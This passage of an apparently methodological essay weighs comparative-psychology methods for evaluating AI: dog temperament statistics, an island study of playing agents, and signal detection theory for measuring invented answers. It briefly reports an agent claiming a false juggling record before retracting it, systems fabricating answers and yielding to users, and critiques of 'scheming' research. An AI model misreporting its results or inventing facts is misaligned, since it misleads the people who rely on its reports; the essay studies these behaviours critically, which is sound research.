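Thirteen dogs are too few to show that early reactivity is uninformative. The highest correlation, 0.31, has a 95% interval from about −0.29 to 0.74. If the true correlation were 0.45, a study of this size would find a significant result only about a third of the time. The two tests also differed. The younger dogs heard only the noise, while the older dogs also faced an opening umbrella and a moving toy car. Pijnenburg cites two larger studies that found consistent reactivity, one between 5 and 8 months and one between 6 and 12 months.

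The thesis also compared 27 dogs that qualified for training with 7 that didn't. Qualified dogs stayed closer to their handlers (p = 0.023), but the other four aspects did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence because the difference would not be significant after correction for five comparisons, and the analysis treated 97 observations of 34 dogs as independent.

The adult figure of 0.43 is a more relevant precedent than the puppy figure for a model with fixed weights and no lasting memory, though neither is a forecast for AI. Such a model doesn't mature between the test and its later use. An agent that keeps notes is more like a puppy, so a team should test it again as its notes grow.

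### Watching without a task

In a fixed test, the researcher decides in advance which behaviours count. Ethologists often start by watching, especially with an unfamiliar species, and the island study shows why this is worthwhile. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump. The designers hadn't known their simulator allowed this, so they could not have written a test for it.

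Watching the agents also revealed differences that an average would hide. Agent 12 drew figures on the ground with blocks in 25 consecutive sessions, choosing a new subject each time, while others spent their time climbing or throwing. Agent 10 claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, then checked the timing, found that the cubes had never really flown, cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. A single episode can't establish a disposition, but this one suggests a fixed test in which agents get a flattering result that closer checking would show to be wrong.

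The researchers gave 13 experienced agents and 13 new ones the same four fixed tasks to check whether the experienced agents had learned something on the island. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the new ones. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. The groups did about equally well at building the tallest single tower, though two experienced agents did worse than any new one. Whether the agents' notes helped or hindered them depended on whether the notes were correct.

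The claim that the agents were playing is harder to assess. The paper identifies four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity for its own sake. A language model scored the agents' episodes by comparing them with examples of human play. High scores therefore show that the episodes resemble human play, which the agents could have learned from the many descriptions of games and pretence in their training text. The researchers reply that replaying memorised examples can't fully explain how the agents learned useful things in a new world. This is good evidence of learning, but it doesn't explain why an agent pretended to be the hour hand of a clock. The agents' written explanations of causes are also unreliable. One agent concluded that the ring flew far because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics.

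### Concepts made for AI

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin accept the methods of comparative psychology but doubt that its concepts transfer unchanged. They argue that a language model giving in to a user is doing something different from a person conforming to a group, even if the same word describes both. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) supports this caution by finding that models built very differently from human minds can still match human behaviour closely. Similar test scores are therefore poor evidence that a model and a person produce the behaviour in the same way.

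Some of the dispositions that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want to measure have no obvious animal counterpart, such as source integrity, which involves keeping a document's contents apart from the system's inferences. Others need a new definition. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose to treat the invention of facts as a problem of deciding when to answer, using signal detection theory, which psychologists have long applied to human perception.

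Let H be the share of answerable questions that a system answers, and F the share of unanswerable questions that it answers anyway. With z converting a share into a position on the standard normal curve, the theory defines

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

Suppose system A answers 90% of the answerable questions and 40% of the unanswerable ones, while system B answers 70% and 15%. Their sensitivities are almost equal, at 1.53 and 1.56, so they distinguish the two kinds of question about equally well. Their criteria are −0.51 and 0.26, which means system A is readier to answer and therefore invents more answers. This is a disposition, and an instruction to be more cautious might be enough to correct it. A system with low sensitivity would need better knowledge or better information about what it doesn't know.

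This example supports the case for new concepts, but it also depends on a borrowed method. A concept designed for AI is not guaranteed to be sound either. Summerfield and colleagues found that research on "scheming", which is such a concept, relies on anecdote and loose definitions, as the ape-language studies did. Contreras's questionnaire was specific to language models, but its results still did not match people's ratings of them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin derive their list of dispositions mainly from argument, so researchers still have to find out whether each one is a single coherent trait.

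Experiments could address this dispute for any particular trait. A team could give the same systems a conformity test adapted from human psychology and a purpose-built test of whether they keep to a source document when a user contradicts it. For a hospital, the better test would be the one that more accurately predicted which systems gave in when callers contradicted them.
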